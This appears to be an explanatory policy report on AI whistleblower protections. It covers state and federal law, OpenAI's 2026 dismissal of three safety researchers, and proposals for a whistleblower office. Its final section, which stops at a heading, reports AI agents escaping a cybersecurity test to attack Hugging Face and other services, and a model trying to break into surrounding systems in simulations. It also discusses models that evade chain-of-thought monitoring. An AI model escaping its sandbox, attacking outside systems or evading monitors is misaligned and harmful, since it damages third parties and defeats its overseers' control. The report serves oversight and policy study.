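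Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws are similar enough to serve as a national standard in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they are, while Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. The shared definitions support Davis Wright Tremaine's view, but a developer that followed only California's rules would not meet the 72-hour deadline or the audit requirement. One bill in Congress would displace all three laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows its effect on state law.

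## OpenAI's staff and the right to speak, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, nine months after California's SB 53 took effect. They say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. In a similar dispute in 2024, the company dismissed another safety researcher over an alleged leak. The public also learned that year that OpenAI had tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise the company.

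### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Employees earned these units gradually over several years. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose units they had already earned. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which covers only secrets, this agreement would have stopped former employees from criticising the company even on the basis of public facts.

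Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, and said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. He later estimated that the equity was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

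Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that carried Altman's signature and allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and removed that promise from its standard exit papers.

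### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast that June. He said he had shared a brainstorming document he considered harmless with three outside researchers. He said he had also sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models. According to him, the company said the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised, including to the board, led to his departure. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI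 #8*, qualifies the details with "at least according to Leopold". No independent investigation appears to have tested either account.

### "A Right to Warn" and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six did not give their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, whereas no law yet covered many of the risks of AI. They asked companies to:

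- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop withholding vested pay from people who criticise them
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- let staff raise such concerns with the same bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

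Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) described the letter as part of a pattern already seen at Meta and Google. A company funds a safety or ethics team, executives lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and some of the staff go public.

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids obstructing such reports. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC appears not to have announced any action.

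A group of senators also questioned the company that month, in a letter available from Senator Schatz's office. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from reprisals and asked whether it did the same for its own staff. OpenAI cited an anonymous hotline and later published its internal policy on raising concerns.

These changes largely met the first request and part of the second. OpenAI does not appear to have accepted the fourth. The third became the centre of the dispute in 2026, because it would have let current employees talk to independent experts.

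### The work of the three researchers

Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. They and their co-authors, including Jasmine Wang, argued that developers should preserve this text because it helps people see how a model makes decisions. OpenAI later used chain-of-thought records to investigate how its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

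Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

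Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

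Wang wanted AI development to slow down. She coined the term "pacing" for this, and in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that used it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether OpenAI had assessed how "opaque recurrence" would affect oversight of its agents. With opaque recurrence, a model passes internal numbers back through itself instead of writing each step as text.

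Later that month OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October.

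| | Reason each reports hearing | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same comment about Signal |
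| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem |

According to Financial Express, Wang had access to the inbox because she had once needed it for recruiting, and it appeared together with her own email on her phone. All three say they received no written explanation.

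On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information and said they had dealt with outsiders only as far as their jobs required. They added that the company had been writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Balesni had kept his managers informed. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outside experts.

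OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. They agreed that the whole industry must commit to keeping models monitorable, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also claimed there was "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI has not published details of any violation.

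Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, and OpenAI has confirmed that Signal was part of the reason. They disagree about whether the researchers passed on secrets or broke a rule that existed at the time, and about why OpenAI dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. OpenAI's public charge, mishandling sensitive information, is broader than leaking Astra's design to a journalist, so the three could have broken the company's rules even if they had nothing to do with the article.

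### Developments since October

The researchers feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but so far it has not. Later in October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. METR has hired Greenblatt.

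On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, the state especially needs insiders who can say what the company left out.

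None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI by early December 2026.

### Whether California law would have protected them

Talking to METR was probably not a protected disclosure. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports to government agencies, to public bodies holding an inquiry, and to people in the company who can investigate or correct the violation. It protects a report even when making it is part of the employee's job, but Korbak's role as METR's contact would not make METR a listed recipient.

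The researchers' complaints inside the company give them a better case. Balesni took his proposal to an executive and a board member, and Korbak says he warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. Because both helped investigate the attack, they probably count as covered employees under SB 53. Wang's coverage depends on her exact duties.

They would still have to show that the law covers their warnings. No California law requires a readable chain of thought, so the general law would cover a proposal to preserve it only in certain cases, such as if OpenAI had broken a promise about this in its safety framework. Under SB 53, a court might find a warning about the industry's future designs too general to describe a specific danger.

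OpenAI could also argue that the three revealed trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for revealing them. Federal law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it has no such exception for disclosures to independent evaluators.

### Why motive is hard to prove

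Employers in California can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. The best evidence of that reason is usually in the company's own messages and in managers' memories, and an employee may need a lawsuit to obtain it.

If Korbak sued under the general law over his internal complaints, he would have to link his dismissal to a protected disclosure before OpenAI had to justify it, as under SB 53. Since 2024 the general law has made this easier by presuming retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected disclosure, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Ninety days before 1 October was 3 July, so the period covers anything he said about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it had dismissed other employees for using disappearing messages even though they had raised no safety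 concerns. Its defence would be much weaker if it had tolerated such messages from others.

The public evidence fits more than one explanation. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons OpenAI gave for the three dismissals were weak and probably pretexts, partly because they differed even though OpenAI dismissed all three people at the same hour. But OpenAI would also have given different reasons if the three had broken different rules, and a single investigation could have uncovered all the violations. Because of the news report about Astra, OpenAI also had a reason to look for a leak, apart from any wish to silence critics.

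The researchers' safety work made them leading suspects for leaking. They wanted to keep models monitorable, so they had talked to an outside expert on the subject. A manager could have dismissed them out of an honest fear of leaks, irritation with their campaign, or both. Disappearing messages made the question harder to settle, since the missing texts might have proved the researchers' guilt or innocence.

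Balesni has also expressed some doubt. He first wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", in a post quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). After the Journal's report, he said part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation by paranoid and exhausted people.

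### Protecting secrets and consulting experts

AI companies have good reason to guard their secrets. The Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. A design is also easier to steal than a finished model, because an employee can explain the main idea of a design in a short message, while stealing a model requires copying an enormous file of parameters. If a design makes models more capable but harder to monitor, a leak could help other companies build such models too.

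However, an outside expert can hardly judge how a design affects monitoring without knowing something about the design. Employees may lawfully take that information to certain officials, but those officials may not have the expertise to assess it. METR's researchers do, but they depend on the company to give them access and on its staff to be candid.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), argues that under voluntary oversight a company shares only what it wants. All three help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. OpenAI had signed the White House accord, which relies on outside auditors, two days before the dismissals, though the timing does not prove a connection. Still, auditors need employees who are willing to tell them what is going wrong, and Korbak and Wang say that former colleagues are now afraid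 to do so or may become afraid. The evidence for this fear so far is what the dismissed researchers report hearing from people still at the company.

Korbak wants companies to give staff clear rules for dealing with auditors. Anthropic took a step in that direction in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. Under the agreement, Anthropic's employees should share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories, including model architectures. Such a rule would have let Korbak know what he could tell METR about an incident. But an engineer who thought a new architecture was dangerous still could not discuss it freely with METR.

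## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the proposal for a whistleblower office

California's whistleblower laws protect some staff of AI companies, but only in that state and mostly for reporting breaches of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 15 May 2025, would protect staff across the United States, including those who report serious dangers that break no law. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes rewards for whistleblowers and an office to receive their reports, neither of which the bill provides.

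### Who could report, and what

The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Their employer can be any business that pays them for their work, with no compute threshold or revenue test. The bill also isn't limited to people who work on safety, so an engineer who maintains a training cluster would have the same protection as a safety researcher. SB 53 probably leaves that engineer out.

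An employer could not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass these people for reporting either of the following:

- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means
- an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

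An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable. A warning about weak defences against foreign spies, like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent to OpenAI's board, would probably qualify as a report of a vulnerability even if nobody had stolen anything.

The bill would protect employees who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could report to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation. It would not protect reports to the press or independent evaluators, so it would not have covered what OpenAI's dismissed researchers told METR.

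### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the main protection for most staff at frontier developers, does not cover reports of dangers that are legal. Federal law does not cover them either. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal law has no general rule for private-sector whistleblowers, only separate statutes for industries such as railways and food processing.

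LawAI illustrates the gap with a hypothetical model that gives very effective help with making biological weapons if users make a little effort to get round its safeguards. The company knows this from its own tests and releases the model anyway. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not stop the company from firing an employee who tells the government.

LawAI wrote this while SB 53 was still a bill. The final law would protect a safety researcher in that example, but its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. If the model instead gave expert help with conventional explosives, another of LawAI's examples, the researcher would probably have no protection for reporting only the danger. LawAI had also praised the draft of SB 53 for including contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law does not mention them.

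LawAI recommended the "substantial and specific danger" standard for a federal law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 already applies this standard to federal employees, and the new bill uses the same words.

Trade secret law could weaken this protection. The federal exception for confidential disclosures to officials covers only suspected violations of the law, and the bill protects only "lawful" acts of reporting. Suppose an engineer gives a senator the details of a secret model design to warn that it is dangerous, though legal. The company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful, so the bill does not apply. The engineer could leave out the details, but the senator's staff would then find it harder to judge the danger.

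### From the Labor Department to court

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under a procedure that Congress created for people who report air-safety problems. The employee would have to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the retaliation. If the Secretary did not make a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal district court and ask for a jury trial.

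An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority and receives twice the lost pay with interest, plus damages that include legal costs. The Secretary or the court can add other remedies. Officials don't have to wait for any of this before acting on the original report, which matters because a 29-day training run could finish well within 180 days.

The deadline for suing is less clear. The bill rules out a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the important facts, and in any case after ten years. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a policy analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), takes the later of the first two dates as the limit, but the wording could also mean the earlier. Someone dismissed on 1 March 2027 who knew the important facts at once would have until 2033 on the first reading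 and until 2030 on the second. The ten-year limit supports the first reading, because on the second no lawsuit could start after six years and the ten-year limit would never apply.

These limits apply only to lawsuits. A complaint to the Labor Department has its own deadline under the air-safety procedure, and an employee who misses it may never reach court.

No contract or company policy could take these rights away, and a company could not force an employee into private arbitration before a complaint. OpenAI's old exit agreements therefore could not have removed the bill's protection from a former employee who went to a regulator, though they could still have frightened people who did not know that.

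### Status in Congress

Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced S.1792 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House version, H.R.3460, according to MeriTalk. As of February 2026, AIP's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, showed no action on the bill since its introduction.

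The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) rather than to Grassley's Judiciary Committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the HELP chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had criticised SB 53 as a model for federal law, also backs it, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025).

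In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports the attempt and describes the bill as still pending on 5 November. It is unclear who objected or why. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills from passing quickly that month, but neither appears to have been Grassley's.

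Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will take control of both houses in January, with 56 of 100 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley will lose his chairmanship, but his Democratic co-sponsors will be in the majority.

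### Amendments from AIWI and CARMA

Gitau and colleagues wrote their analysis for AIWI, the whistleblower support group, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They support the bill and want it to pass, ideally with these changes:

| Subject | The bill | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Protects reports about federal law only | Protect reports about breaches of state AI law too |
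| Outside evaluators | No protection from a developer that does not pay them | Protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement |
| Colleagues | No explicit protection for helping another whistleblower or refusing an unlawful order | Protect both |
| Timing | Employee must show a link to the report | Presume retaliation within 90 days of the report |
| Equity | No mention | Count it as part of the doubled back pay |
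| Visas | No mention | Give threatened employees permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable during the case |
| Interim help | None specified | Let a court intervene before the case ends |
| Confidentiality agreements | Cannot override the bill | Ban agreements that discourage reporting |
| Penalties | None beyond what the employee wins | Fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison for individuals |
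| Going public | No protection | Protect it under certain conditions |

Gitau and colleagues first object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which no other federal whistleblower law uses. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however weak. They would delete the phrase so that the employee had to establish only the danger.

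This may overstate the burden, because an employee only needs a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the phrase is a problem when an employee needs to report quickly. Suppose an engineer discovers in the morning that a model in training is evading its monitors and calls a regulator that afternoon. The company can argue that it had not yet failed to respond, so the engineer would be legally safer waiting while the run continued.

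The proposal on outside evaluators also has a precedent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. The Labor Department at first interpreted the law narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later extended the protection to contractors' employees. Evaluators who test a model under an unpaid partnership are in a similar position, because they may see a developer misreport results but do not work for that developer.

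Equity may matter most to the employee. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year in total, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If half is equity and a dismissed engineer is out of work for a year, doubling only the cash part gives about $557,000, while doubling everything gives about $1.1 million. The bill probably already lets employees recover equity they have fully earned. The case law on equity they would have earned later is thin and inconsistent.

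The 90-day presumption comes from California law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) mentions a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that her objections played no part and that it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under the presumption, a company in that position would have to rebut the inference of retaliation if the objection was a protected report.

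A fine of 1 percent of annual revenue would be $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, fifty times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. Without a fine, a company that retaliates against a whistleblower pays at most what it owes that person.

### Leaks, false alarms and vague dangers

LawAI points out that if a whistleblower law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could steal a rival's parameters by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

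The bill limits this risk by protecting only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. But those officials include every member of Congress, and few congressional offices are equipped to guard technical secrets. LawAI suggests that, if companies are worried, the law could protect only reports to a designated office that can handle them securely. If that office ignored a report, the employee would have no other protected way to raise the concern.

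Gitau and colleagues want to widen the choice instead. Under conditions similar to the EU's, they would protect an employee who goes public after official channels have failed, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They would also protect anyone who reasonably believes that an official report would be futile or lead to retaliation. Retaliation is so common that many employees could reasonably believe this from the start. Since the proposal excludes classified information but not trade secrets, this broader protection would give companies a legitimate complaint about leaks.

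False alarms are a smaller problem under the bill as it stands. An employee may misread a test result or exaggerate one out of resentment, but a false alarm would mainly waste officials' time. The bill pays nothing for reports, and a report cannot stop a run or lead to a fine unless officials investigate and have some other legal power to act.

Companies can also object that they cannot know in advance what a court will treat as a danger. Gitau and colleagues reply that there are three decades of case law on the phrase "substantial and specific danger", from disputes involving federal employees. That gives judges a starting point, but it may not settle whether a warning about an unfinished model is specific enough. A report that the model helped to design a pathogen in a test would be fairly specific, while a general fear that the next model will be uncontrollable probably would not be.

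### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker, of the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND, studied what makes people report wrongdoing and what holds them back. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that assists whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Slightly over half concern companies, and most of the rest concern government bodies.

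For each case they spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields. These record who the whistleblower was, what the organisation did, how and why the person reported it, and what happened next. They left a field blank rather than guess, so many results are ranges. For example, 15 of the 30 whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree and the education of 5 was unknown, so the share with a postgraduate degree is between 50 and 67 percent.

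| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower worked for the organisation | 90–93% |
| Moral motive, at least in part | at least 87% |
| Grudge among the motives | at least 33% |
| Financial motive, at least in part | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost the job unjustly | 20–30% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Final report went outside the organisation | at least 83% |

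The low figure for financial motives does not show that rewards are ineffective, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. A grudge does not make a report false either, and the reports of at least ten people who had one were still good enough to put them on a list of notable cases.

Only four people sought anonymity. All of them went to journalists or WikiLeaks, and two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a government office could keep an employee's name secret.

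At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. That was often soon enough, because the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. But an engineer who hesitated for several months over a dangerous training run would often speak up only after it had finished.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who came forward and succeeded. They tried to compensate by noting what was known about colleagues who stayed silent, but there was little such evidence. The study can therefore describe whistleblowers but can't show what would lead a silent employee to become one. Famous cases are also less likely to involve an anonymous source. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 4 out of 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 5 to 30 percent.

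Some findings agree with a 2010 study, cited by Beri and Baker, of 26 people who reported fraud by drug companies. They named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although the law entitled them to a share of the money recovered. Half of them had stress-related health problems. Both studies depend partly on what whistleblowers say about themselves, and few people would say they acted out of greed.

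### A whistleblower office

From these cases and earlier research, Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an office that would receive and investigate reports from the whole AI industry:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty that results from their report.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for complaints.
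4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities against hackers.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and compulsory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
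10. Offer advice to people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

The bill in Congress contains only the ban on retaliation. The EU's whistleblower tool already accepts anonymous reports but pays no rewards. Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats, and three of those four worked for private companies, so witness protection may be reasonable even for engineers.

LawAI also wants a formal place for whistleblowers to report, and thought the Bureau of Industry and Security would be a natural choice if it kept collecting reports from frontier developers. That reporting system has since collapsed, so the office would have to build its expertise elsewhere. Beri and Baker expect the office could also help enforce chip export controls and international AI agreements.

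### Evidence on rewards

The main model is the reward programme run by the SEC, the financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their reports lead to. Beri and Baker cite a figure of more than $4 billion in penalties from the programme between 2010 and 2023. The SEC also found that 62 percent of whistleblowers were insiders, a smaller share than the 90 percent or more among the famous cases. Outsiders can sometimes expose financial fraud using publicly available figures, as Harry Markopolos did with Bernard Madoff's, but they have much less information about a model that is still in training.

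The $4 billion shows that useful reports arrived, but not how many would have come without payment. Experiments are better evidence of that. A 2023 review found that rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, but found conflicting results on whether payment weakens moral motives. Experiments also cannot reproduce the experience of losing a career.

In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say the 30 to 50 staff who sort the tips are far too few, since each would have to deal with roughly 500 to 830 a year. Beri and Baker argue that many unhelpful tips do not weaken a law as long as they rarely lead to a penalty. If false reports often succeeded, companies would expect a fine whether they obeyed or not and would have less reason to obey. An AI office would probably receive fewer tips, but each could take longer to check,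 and a training run could finish during a delay of a few weeks.

The bill's lack of rewards is a little surprising given Grassley's record. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, he worked on the 1986 revival of the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government. AI company employees can already use that law, and they can use the SEC's whistleblower programme if their employer misleads investors. But the SEC's rewards are a share of the penalty, so under its model the reports of dangerous but legal conduct that make the bill distinctive would earn nothing.

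### What a reward would be worth

Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The table compares that sum with an SEC-style reward under several existing penalties, to show roughly how large penalties would have to be for a reward to match it. The comparison is illustrative, since none of the laws that set these penalties pays whistleblowers.

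| Penalty | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the maximum per violation in California | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $3 million, the higher maximum in New York and Illinois | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| $150 million, the EU's 3 percent for a company with $5 billion in turnover | $15 million | $45 million |

In money alone, reporting is worthwhile only if

chance of a penalty × reward > chance of losing the equity × value of the equity

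If the $1 million penalty is certain and the employee gets 30 percent, the award is $300,000, so reporting makes financial sense only if the chance of losing $2 million in equity is under 15 percent. If the employee gets 10 percent, that chance must be under 5 percent. Both limits halve if there is only an even chance of a penalty. In Beri and Baker's sample, 20 to 30 percent of whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly. For the award to match the full $2 million, the penalty would have to be $6.7 million at the 30 percent rate and $20 million at the 10 percent rate.

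Legal protection reduces the employee's expected loss. With a 25 percent chance of losing the equity, that loss is $500,000. If the employee could win the equity back in court in 60 percent of such cases, the expected loss would fall to $200,000, and a guaranteed reward of $300,000 would be larger. This calculation ignores the years the case might take, the doubled back pay and the effect on the rest of the person's career.

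Kokotajlo gave up his equity without expecting a reward, and most of the 30 whistleblowers also had moral reasons. The calculation matters more for colleagues who share their concerns but are less willing to risk so much. Beri and Baker suggest paying more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent unless AI penalties are large enough to make up the difference. They also advise introducing the programme gradually, because companies could cite very high penalties and rewards as a reason to refuse audits.

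## The training runs that companies suspended in 2026

Even a well-protected whistleblower can only warn officials about a dangerous training run, not stop it. In 2026, OpenAI suspended parts of its own training after its agents attacked other companies' systems in July, and again after an agent reached the internet in September. Anthropic suspended some training and testing after similar incidents. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart.

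### The Hugging Face attack and the August pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

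OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring. Other research and work on customer products continued.

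OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the July attack. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's own safety rules, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

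The longest delay affected OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company held it back while using smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. OpenAI described the larger runs it had held back as training for future versions of Astra. It released Astra itself on 3 September.

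The new requirements included automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which advanced models use tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying behaviour. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they are supposed to pause the activity. A company following this procedure could halt a run in about an hour, whereas New York's law will give it 72 hours to report an incident. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation of the work it covers.

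OpenAI also tested whether its models would repeat the July attack. In a simulation, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and a model can behave differently outside a simulation.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

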